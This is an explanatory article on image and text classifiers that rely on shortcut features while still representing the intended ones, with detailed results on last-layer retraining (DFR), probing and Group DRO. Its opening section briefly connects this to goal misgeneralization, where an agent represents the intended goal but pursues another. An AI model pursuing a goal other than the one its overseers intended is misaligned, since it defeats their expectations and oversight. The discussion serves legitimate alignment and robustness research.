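# Shortcut-using classifiers that still represent the intended feature

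## Features a network represents and features its output depends on

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually make one by training a neural network, adjusting its weights until its labels match the ones that people gave to a set of training photographs. A good match does not show how the network arrives at its labels. If almost every gull in the training set has water behind it, a network can score well by detecting water, and it will then mislabel a gull in a forest. Experiments have shown that such a network has often learned about gulls anyway. The numbers inside it can contain good information about the bird even when the label depends on the background.

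A similar gap may exist in systems that act. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to solve mazes in which the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went competently to the corner. If its network still represents where the cheese is, it is unclear whether that is enough to say that the agent knows the intended goal but doesn't pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had already distinguished in theory between a learned system that adopts the training objective as its own and one that represents it only in its model of the world. Most of the evidence comes from bird classifiers and similar models. These have no goals, but researchers can measure which features they represent and which features their output depends on.

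### Encoder, last layer and shortcut

A classifier of this sort has two parts. The encoder is every layer of the network up to the last, and it turns an image $x$ into a vector of activations $h(x)$, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. The last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes a single score is enough,

$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b,$$

and the classifier answers "waterbird" when the score is positive and "landbird" when it is negative. The last layer can only weigh what the encoder hands it. So when a classifier goes by the background, there are two places to look for the fault. Either the encoder computes nothing useful about the bird, or it does and the last layer gives that information too little weight.

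Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the weights of both parts together so as to minimize the average loss over the $n$ training images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score leans toward the wrong one. Nothing in the formula mentions birds or backgrounds. A kind of photograph that makes up one percent of the training set has one percent of the say in the average.

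The terms "intended feature" and "shortcut feature" come from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape. Shape was the intended feature, the one the designers wanted the network to use, though Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Position was a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not where that correlation breaks. Many later papers call the two kinds of feature "core" and "spurious". Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network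 could not have learned from the data alone which one its designers intended.

The same survey describes a less clear-cut, real-world case, in which a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

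### Waterbirds

For controlled experiments, researchers use datasets with a shortcut deliberately built in, most often Waterbirds. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled waterbirds, and all other birds are labeled landbirds. The bird is the intended feature. The background is the shortcut, because in the training set 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.

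Each combination of label and shortcut value makes up a group, so Waterbirds has four.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four sizes in a different order, which gives 3,498 to waterbirds on water and 56 to landbirds on water. This looks like a mistake. Both assignments fit the 95% figure, since each puts 5% of each kind of bird on the wrong background, but Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. The assignment in the table above also appears in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and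 colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, and in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

A rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but get every image in the two small groups wrong. Because average accuracy barely reflects these errors, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy a classifier reaches on any group. To measure it on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues made a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, in the standard way. It reached 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group.

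The 60% worst-group accuracy is well above zero, so the network was not following the pure background rule. It had also labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but the way it fitted those few images did not carry over to new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, average accuracy stayed at 95.7% and worst-group accuracy dropped to 21.3%. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends a good deal on such settings, even when the data and the training objective stay the same. It also measures only the output labels, so a score of 60% could come from an encoder that represents birds poorly or from a good encoder with a badly weighted last layer.

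### Decodable and used

Distinguishing the features a network represents from those its output depends on requires looking at its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a second classifier that predicts a chosen property from the first network's activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on images for which the property is known, records the activations, fits the probe to part of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well above chance, the property is decodable from the activations.

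Probe accuracy well above chance needs careful interpretation. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, and that a flexible probe may memorize its training examples, in which case a high score reflects the probe rather than the network. Linear probes are less prone to memorizing. A linear probe on the encoder's output also has exactly the same form as a last layer. If it can read the bird type, some last layer would have classified by bird type, even though the network's actual last layer does not.

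A network uses a feature if changing the feature in the input, or its representation in the activations, changes the output. To test whether a bird classifier uses the background, one can put the same bird on a different background and see whether the predicted label changes, or keep the image the same and overwrite the intermediate activations that represent the background.

A feature can be decodable without the network using it, because the probe has its own weights. A successful probe proves that a readout exists, but not that the network's later layers contain a similar one. Belinkov considers this the main limitation of probing, which finds a correlation between activations and a property without reference to the network's original task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property of sentences considerably above chance even when the property was random noise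 irrelevant to the network's task. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports a starker case in a network that predicts the next state of a physical system. A linear probe could read the system's energy from the network's activations almost perfectly, yet setting the energy direction in those activations to other values changed the next prediction no more than altering a random direction did.

A network's output can also depend on a feature that a given probe at a given layer fails to detect, even though information about the feature must pass through the network. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the feature is their product. Neither activation alone predicts the feature, and a linear probe fitted by logistic regression will have zero weights and do no better than chance. A later layer can still multiply the two activations and base the whole output on the result. Huang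 and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and causal effect in both directions inside one network that counts objects. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information once it has been found, and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

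### A classifier with two weights

For example, suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the encoder outputs two numbers, the intended feature $c$ and the shortcut $s$. The intended feature always equals $y$, while the shortcut equals $y$ in 95% of cases. The last layer computes the score $4s + 1c$ and outputs its sign.

| $c$ (equals $y$) | $s$ | Score $4s + 1c$ | Answer | Score $1s + 4c$ | Answer |
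|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +5 | right | +5 | right |
| +1 | −1 | −3 | wrong | +3 | right |
| −1 | +1 | +3 | wrong | −3 | right |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | right | −5 | right |

The original classifier is right 95% of the time but wrong whenever $s$ and $c$ disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A probe on the two activations still recovers $c$ perfectly, with weight 1 on $c$ and 0 on $s$, even though the predicted labels alone would suggest that the classifier has no access to $c$. Swapping the last layer's two weights, as in the right-hand columns, fixes the classifier completely without changing the encoder.

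Whether the original classifier uses $c$ depends on what one takes as the output. Flipping $c$ moves the score by 2, so the score depends on $c$. The label never does, because flipping $s$ moves the score by 8 and $s$ always outweighs $c$. If the weights were 4 and 0, the score would not depend on $c$ either, but $c$ would be just as decodable. Studies that measure use by changes in the label will miss an influence that studies of the score detect, and the two kinds of results are easy to confuse.

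The toy resembles some real classifiers. If its shortcut were removed by setting $s$ to zero, the score would be $c$ and the classifier would always be right. Kirichenko and colleagues did roughly this with Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 with standard training had 73.8% accuracy on its worst group when tested on ordinary Waterbirds images, and 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A second network, whose training set contained no birds on the wrong background, went from 38.4% to 94%. For comparison, a network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. All of these networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, so some of what they represented about birds may have come from there rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird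 alone and the background alone, which is the additive form that the toy assumes.

The toy example is misleading in one respect, because standard training on just these two numbers would not stop at weights of 4 and 1. Since $c$ is always right, raising its weight always lowers the average loss, so training would keep raising it. Real networks first have to compute $c$ from pixels, and how hard that is compared with computing $s$ is a large part of why training ends up with weights like these.

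### The belief that networks drop the harder feature

In 2020 the more pessimistic reading had strong support. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label and differ only in how complicated a boundary a classifier needs to exploit them. In one dataset, every image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. After training, the researchers tested which half the networks relied on by randomizing one at a time. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the digits among images, but stayed essentially the same when they shuffled the photographs. This held for four standard architectures, though one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

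The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. In a synthetic dataset where the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, they reached about 95% on new data. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and an idealized dataset, that training increases the weights on the simple feature and leaves those on the complex feature close to their random starting values. They concluded that networks can rely exclusively on the simplest feature and "remain invariant" to all the others. On that view, the problem is in what the network learns, so much of the work on shortcuts tried to change how the whole network trains.

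The shuffling experiments are good evidence of which features a network's output depends on, but they don't show which features can be decoded from its encoder. A last layer with weights 4 and 0, with the 0 on $c$, would pass every one of these tests for "invariance" even if $c$ were intact in the encoder. The theorem bounds the size of certain weights, but a small weight can leave a signal that a probe could amplify. Two years later, Kirichenko and colleagues trained their own networks on the same kind of stacked images and investigated a different question by discarding the last layer and fitting a new one. They noted that their results did not contradict the earlier ones.

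## Retraining only the last layer

If a classifier's errors come from its last layer, replacing that layer alone should correct most of them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they called deep feature reweighting (DFR). They took networks that had gone through standard training on data with a shortcut, kept each encoder fixed, and fitted a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The new layer is also a linear probe for the intended feature, so DFR can both repair a classifier and measure how well its encoder represents that feature.

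### The procedure

On Waterbirds, DFR has five steps.

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the 4,795 training images in the standard way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the encoder. Run the encoder on the validation set, 1,199 images that it has not trained on, and store the 2,048 activations that it outputs for each image.
3. Draw a subset in which all four groups have the same size. The validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, so the subset contains all of these, plus 133 random landbirds on each background.
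4. Rescale every activation to have mean zero and standard deviation one, then fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty that predicts the bird type from the activations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights from the ten fits. The result is the new last layer.

With $y_i = +1$ for a waterbird, $y_i = -1$ for a landbird and $m = 532$ images in the subset, the fourth step looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

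$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The first term is the average loss, as in standard training, but on balanced data. Half the birds of each type now have water behind them, so an activation that responds only to the background doesn't help predict the label. Any weight on it raises the loss on images where it misleads by more than it lowers the loss on the others. The second term is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to set unhelpful ones to exactly zero. In the earlier example, where the classifier's score was $4s + 1c$, refitting on balanced data would reduce the weight on the shortcut $s$ to zero and keep a positive weight on $c$.

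The penalty matters because there are about four times as many activations as images, so the layer could separate the 532 images in many ways that would fail on new ones. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the penalty's strength $\lambda$, the only setting that DFR has to tune, by fitting the layer on half of the validation set with each of seven candidate values and keeping the value with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the layer on the whole set.

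Averaging the weights of linear classifiers is the same as averaging their scores, and it means the final layer is fitted to more of the landbirds than a single subset contains. The effect was clearer on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where worst-group accuracy was 85% with a single fit and 88.6% with an average of three.

Retraining the last layer also works better with images the encoder has not seen before. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subset from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% when they used validation images. Their explanation is that the encoder has already fitted the few training images in the rare groups, so its activations for them differ from its activations for new images in the same groups. A plot of the Waterbirds activations showed this shift. A last layer retrained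 on the training images is therefore fitted to somewhat different activations from those it receives at test time.

### Results on four datasets

Besides Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on one more image dataset and two text datasets. In CelebA, the classifier has to tell blond hair from other hair. The shortcut is gender, since 94% of the blond people are women and blond men make up only 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, the classifier reads pairs of sentences and has to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut is negation words such as "never", which are common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, the classifier has to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is mentions of gender, race, religion or sexual orientation, which are more common in toxic comments. For both text datasets, the network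 was BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by mean accuracy, in percent. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data. The last column is for Group DRO, which retrains the whole network.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
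| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

The gain from DFR was largest on CelebA, at 41 points, and smallest on MultiNLI, at 9. Mean accuracy fell by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected, since the classifier stops using a shortcut that usually helps.

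The balanced images alone could hardly have taught a network to recognize birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on group-balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they refitted only the last layer. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7%, so retraining more of the network lowered accuracy. The comparison is weaker evidence on CelebA, where training all the layers from scratch gave 77.8%. Hair color is evidently easier to learn from a few hundred pictures than bird type.

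DFR also helps explain why some training settings produce low scores. With ten times the usual penalty on large weights, the Waterbirds network classified only 24.1% of its worst group correctly, about 50 points below the network trained with the usual penalty. After DFR, it reached 88.0%, about 5 points below the usual network after the same treatment. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore due to the last layer, and the encoder's output still contained nearly as much usable information about the birds.

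A new last layer could also have helped for a reason unrelated to the balanced data, such as being fitted from scratch on unfamiliar images. To test this, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the group balance of the training set and the held-out set independently. Refitting brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. A last layer fitted at a given balance also scored about the same as a whole network trained at that balance, and the match was closest on CivilComments. One would expect this if the balance of the training data mainly affected the last layer and had little effect on what the encoder represents. Hill and colleagues still rank DFR as the best-performing form of last-layer retraining.

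The networks in the table all started from pretrained weights. When Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from scratch, DFR helped much less, raising accuracy on birds with the wrong background from 67.4% to 73.3%.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, was the leading method when DFR appeared. Sagawa and colleagues developed their version of it in the same paper that introduced Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss, Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

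$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a number $q_g$ for every group, and the four numbers for Waterbirds add up to one. After each training example, it multiplies the number for that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales all of them so that they again add up to one. It then adjusts the network's weights by an amount proportional to $q_g$. Groups that the network handles badly gain influence until their loss comes down.

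Group DRO has little effect if the network can fit every training image perfectly, because even the worst group's loss is then close to zero, leaving almost nothing to correct. On CelebA, with ordinary settings, it had the same worst-group accuracy as standard training, 41.1%. To improve on this, Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the network from fitting the training data completely. A strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping training early raised it to 88.3%. On Waterbirds, adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss also raised worst-group accuracy, from 84.6% to 90.5%. The term is larger for small groups, so the network fits them more closely, which helps offset their larger drop in accuracy on new images.

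DFR reaches about the same accuracy as Group DRO with much less labelling and training. Group DRO needs group labels for every training image, 162,770 in CelebA, whereas DFR needs them only for the validation set of about 20,000. Group DRO also requires training the whole network several times to find good settings. The comparison is not entirely even, because DFR fits its last layer on the validation images, while Group DRO uses them only to choose settings. Spread Spurious Attribute, which also trains on the labelled validation images, scored within 4 points of DFR on every dataset, slightly lower on Waterbirds and CivilComments and slightly higher on the other two.

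### Birds without backgrounds

DFR shows that some last layer can classify by the bird. In a separate test, replacing the backgrounds with grey raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94% in a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background. Nothing was retrained, so the original last layer must already have put substantial weight on activations that carry the bird type. A probe could not have shown this, because it trains new weights.

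However, a picture with a grey background is easier for the encoder because it has no scenery to process, and the encoder might represent a bird well against grey but poorly against a forest. DFR avoids this problem because it reads the bird type from images that still have their backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to encoders trained without any examples from the minority groups. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. On CivilComments, removing the minority groups left only toxic comments that mentioned one of the listed identities and non-toxic comments that did not. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy there from 8.4% to 66.5%.

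The balanced data for these refits came from the original training set and included the rare images that the researchers had withheld from the encoder. On CelebA, the refitted classifier did 8 points better than when the encoder had also trained on those images, which are counterexamples to the shortcut. This supports the explanation that an encoder's activations for images it has already fitted are a poor guide to its activations for new ones.

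Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether backgrounds are simply easier for networks to learn than birds by reversing the task, so that the label was the type of background and the bird was the shortcut. The birds now misled the network. With the usual 95% correlation, it got 77.4% of its worst group right on complete images and 93.1% when the researchers removed the birds. With no minority examples in training, the two figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. A network trained on backgrounds alone reached 92.4%, so the shortcut had done essentially no harm to the encoder's representation of backgrounds. In this dataset at least, either feature can serve as the shortcut for the other, and the network represents both.

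### How the two features combine in the score

The additivity of the scores explains the grey-background result. To measure it, Kirichenko and colleagues gave a trained network three versions of each Waterbirds test image: the complete image, the bird on grey, and the background without the bird. For each version they recorded the score for one class before the network turned it into a label, and found that

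$$f(\text{bird on background}) \approx f(\text{bird on grey}) + f(\text{background alone}).$$

Suppose that a duck contributes $+2$ toward "waterbird" and a forest contributes $-3$. The duck in the forest then scores $-1$, and the classifier calls it a landbird. Against a grey background, the duck scores $+2$ and is classified correctly with the same network weights. The scores for complete images followed the bird scores more closely than the background scores, although this network performed much worse on its rare groups than on average. So the bird counted for more than the background on most images, and errors arose where the background's contribution outweighed the bird's.

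If the encoder's activations had responded only to particular combinations, such as a gull over the sea, the score for the whole image would not have followed from the scores for the bird and the background. Reweighting would also have been harder, because there would have been no separate bird contribution to increase. Kirichenko and colleagues take the result to mean that the network processes the two features almost independently and adds them in the last layer. But the measurement covers only the final score, so each activation could still respond to both the bird and the background, as long as the two responses add up.

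### Comparing encoders after standard training and Group DRO

Group DRO changes every weight in the network, so its success seemed to suggest that it improves the encoder's features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by training networks with each method, recording their worst-group accuracy, and then applying DFR to all of them. The table below shows worst-group accuracy in percent, and its Group DRO runs used early stopping.

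| Dataset | Standard training | Standard training, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

The CivilComments figures are higher than in the earlier table because Izmailov and colleagues divided the comments into four broad groups instead of sixteen overlapping ones.

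Refitting two classifiers' last layers by the same procedure on the same images removes most of the difference between those layers, so any remaining performance gap should come from the encoders. On Waterbirds, Group DRO led standard training by 22 points before refitting and trailed it by 1 point afterward. On CelebA, the gap shrank from 47 points to 2. If Group DRO had made bird type or hair color much easier to decode from the encoders' activations, it should have kept a clear lead after DFR.

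The best Group DRO networks also gained almost nothing from DFR on these four datasets, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best DFR could find. Without early stopping, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 68.5% on Waterbirds and 66.3% on CelebA, but DFR raised it to 88.2% and 90.4%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that late in training, a network's last layer may shift weight toward the shortcut while its encoder preserves the information about the intended feature. Early stopping would then help mainly by ending training before the last layer shifts.

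Results were similar for two simpler methods, which give rare groups or rare classes more influence during training. After DFR replaced the last layer, no method beat standard training by more than 1 or 2 points on any dataset. On the dataset of satellite images, which look little like the photographs used for pretraining, the results after DFR were 41.6% for standard training and 42.5% for Group DRO. DFR helps on this dataset partly because the validation and test images are more recent than the training images, and a new last layer can adapt to the difference.

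DFR does not always find the best linear classifier, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. On CivilComments, it lowered Group DRO's result from 80.4% to 77.3%. The original last layer was trained on far more comments than DFR used, and evidently used the same activations better. Accuracy after DFR is therefore a low estimate of how well an encoder represents the intended feature, and differences of a point or two between encoders mean little. A gap that shrinks from 47 points to 2 is much harder to attribute to imperfect fitting.

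### What happens to the shortcut

Retraining the last layer leaves the encoder's activations unchanged, so any information about the shortcut should still be there. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by using the same procedure to predict the shortcut instead of the label. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations predicted the type of background with about 91% accuracy on its worst group, roughly the accuracy DFR achieves for the bird. On MultiNLI, a linear classifier trained on BERT's activations detected negation words in the second sentence with 83.6% accuracy on its worst group.

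How well a probe can decode a shortcut is a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on it. The shortcut became easier to decode during training on MultiNLI, where the corresponding figure before training on the dataset was 69.9%, but there was no consistent change on Waterbirds. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many of the networks, even though their errors on blond men show how much their outputs depended on it.

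The shortcut remains in the activations, so only the weights of the new last layer can keep the classifier from using it, and they do so only in part. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this with a network trained on ImageNet. They fitted two last layers to sort photographs into nine broad classes of object, one using ordinary photographs and the other using photographs in which they had combined objects and backgrounds at random. When an object stood in front of a background from another class, the first classifier predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time. The second did so 11.2% of the time, so it was still far from independent of the background.

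Chew and Wang attribute part of the remaining dependence on the shortcut to averaging just before the last layer. Many image networks compute each feature at every position in a grid and then average over the positions. In a network trained on images that join a digit to a photograph, they found that the same feature often responded to the digit at some positions and to the photograph at others. Averaging merged the two responses into one number. A last layer can sometimes undo such mixing. If one activation equals $c + s$ and another $c - s$, adding them cancels the shortcut, but this requires activations that mix the features in different proportions and enough balanced data to find the right combination. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one, fitted together with the last layer on balanced images, the classifier depended on the photograph almost as fully as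 one trained without the shortcut. The convolutional layers had therefore kept the two features separable, and much of the dependence that DFR could not remove came from the averaging.

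## What the success of last-layer retraining shows

When a new last layer classifies birds correctly on any background, the encoder's activations must contain information that separates waterbirds from landbirds. This doesn't show that the network learned the information from training images in which the background agreed with the label 95% of the time. Pretraining might have supplied it, or the balanced held-out images might account for more of the accuracy than the encoder does. The new classifier may also depend on the shortcut more than its accuracy suggests. When retraining works poorly, the network may have computed the intended feature in an earlier layer and lost it before the last one.

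### Features inherited from pretraining

Most of the image networks in DFR experiments started from weights trained on ImageNet. To measure how much these weights contribute, Izmailov and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to its activations for balanced Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the encoder had also trained on Waterbirds. They repeated this with ConvNext Large, a stronger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose categories include many of the Waterbirds species. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.0% without encoder training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

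On Waterbirds, DFR mostly uses bird features that the network had before it was trained on the dataset. DFR's success shows that standard training did not destroy those features and that the original last layer gave them too little weight. But it is poor evidence that a network will learn such features when a shortcut is available, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

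The MultiNLI results are much better evidence of learning. The table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR, in percent, for four pretrained language models.

| Encoder | Before training on MultiNLI | After training on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 |

Guessing among three possible answers would give about 33%, so the pretrained BERT encoders had almost no features that DFR could use. Training them on data that contained the shortcut roughly doubled their scores. Pretraining was still necessary, because a BERT-Base that started from random weights reached only 45.4% after training and DFR. A linear classifier could detect negation words from that network's activations with 94.9% accuracy, which shows that the network had learned the shortcut far better than the relation between the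 sentences.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested two kinds of images for which ImageNet features should help less. One dataset has satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, grouped by region of the world. The other has chest X-rays, where the network must detect a collapsed lung and the shortcut is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. On both datasets, training on the task improved the DFR score of every network they tried. DFR raised worst-region accuracy on the satellite images from 31.4% with the original last layer to 41.6%. On the X-rays, it raised performance only from 68.8 to 71.6, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means that every sick patient gets a higher score than every healthy one.

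Neither dataset is a clean test, however. A land-use classifier does not need to ignore the region, so the satellite results measure performance on underrepresented regions more than reduced reliance on a shortcut. The X-ray dataset has no healthy patients with chest drains, so Izmailov and colleagues could not build a balanced set and refitted the last layer on all the validation images instead. The small gain could mean that the encoder represented collapsed lungs poorly, but refitting also did little to discourage use of the drain, which still predicted a collapsed lung in those images.

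The most direct evidence against the pretraining explanation comes from Chew and Wang, who trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, with no pretraining, on six datasets. They report percent accuracy on the groups for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. To keep the comparison fair, they added DFR's small balanced set to the other methods' training data.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
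|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes (a digit joined to a photograph) | 67.5 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| Spawrious (computer-generated photographs) | 89.2 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| SpuCo Animals (four classes, background shortcut) | 39.8 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| UrbanCars (several shortcuts at once) | 73.0 | 87.1 | 82.2 |

DFR outperformed standard training on every dataset, by 5 to 23 points, using only features the networks had learned from these datasets. The low score on Waterbirds is probably due more to the dataset than to DFR. Group DRO, which trains every layer with group labels, scored only 3 points higher there, so a few thousand images may be too few to learn bird types from scratch.

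### The balance of the held-out data

DFR also retrains the last layer on images that the encoder has never seen, with group proportions that differ from those of the original training set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tests how much the proportions matter by refitting last layers on held-out data with no balancing, with equal numbers from each class, and with equal numbers from each group, as DFR does. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

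| Dataset | No balancing | Balanced classes | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| MultiNLI | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

Balancing the classes requires no group labels, yet it was nearly as good as DFR on two datasets. In a more surprising experiment, LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the training set and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. This beat class-balanced training on the whole set by up to 17 points, even though it used no extra data and both parts had the same group imbalance. They called it a "free lunch" and left the explanation open. If refitting the last layer on images the network had not seen were enough to produce this gain, the standard account of DFR, in which balanced data stop the shortcut from predicting the label,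 would be incomplete.

Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, a tendency of networks late in training to give all the training images of one class nearly the same activations. These activations would lie close to the class average, which mostly reflects the majority group. For waterbirds, the majority group is birds on water, so a last layer fitted to these activations would be biased toward the shortcut. The activations of held-out images would not have collapsed, and gradient descent on them would move the new last layer toward the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions, that classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

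To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues tracked

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ measures how much activations vary within a class, $\Sigma_R$ measures how far apart the class averages are, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Collapse would drive this number to zero. It did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on training and held-out images stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

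The evidence did not support the part of the hypothesis about margins either. The refitted last layers had not converged to the maximum-margin classifier even after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group correlated only weakly with accuracy on that group, at about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues then tested group balance and found that refitting helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each set and, to make the comparison fair, gave the fully trained networks the data from both sets. As the ratios changed, the correlation between the worst-group accuracy of refitted and fully trained networks averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and more than 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.8 on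 MultiNLI. Each coefficient covers just five ratios, so the lack of a gain when the two sets were equally balanced is stronger evidence than the correlations.

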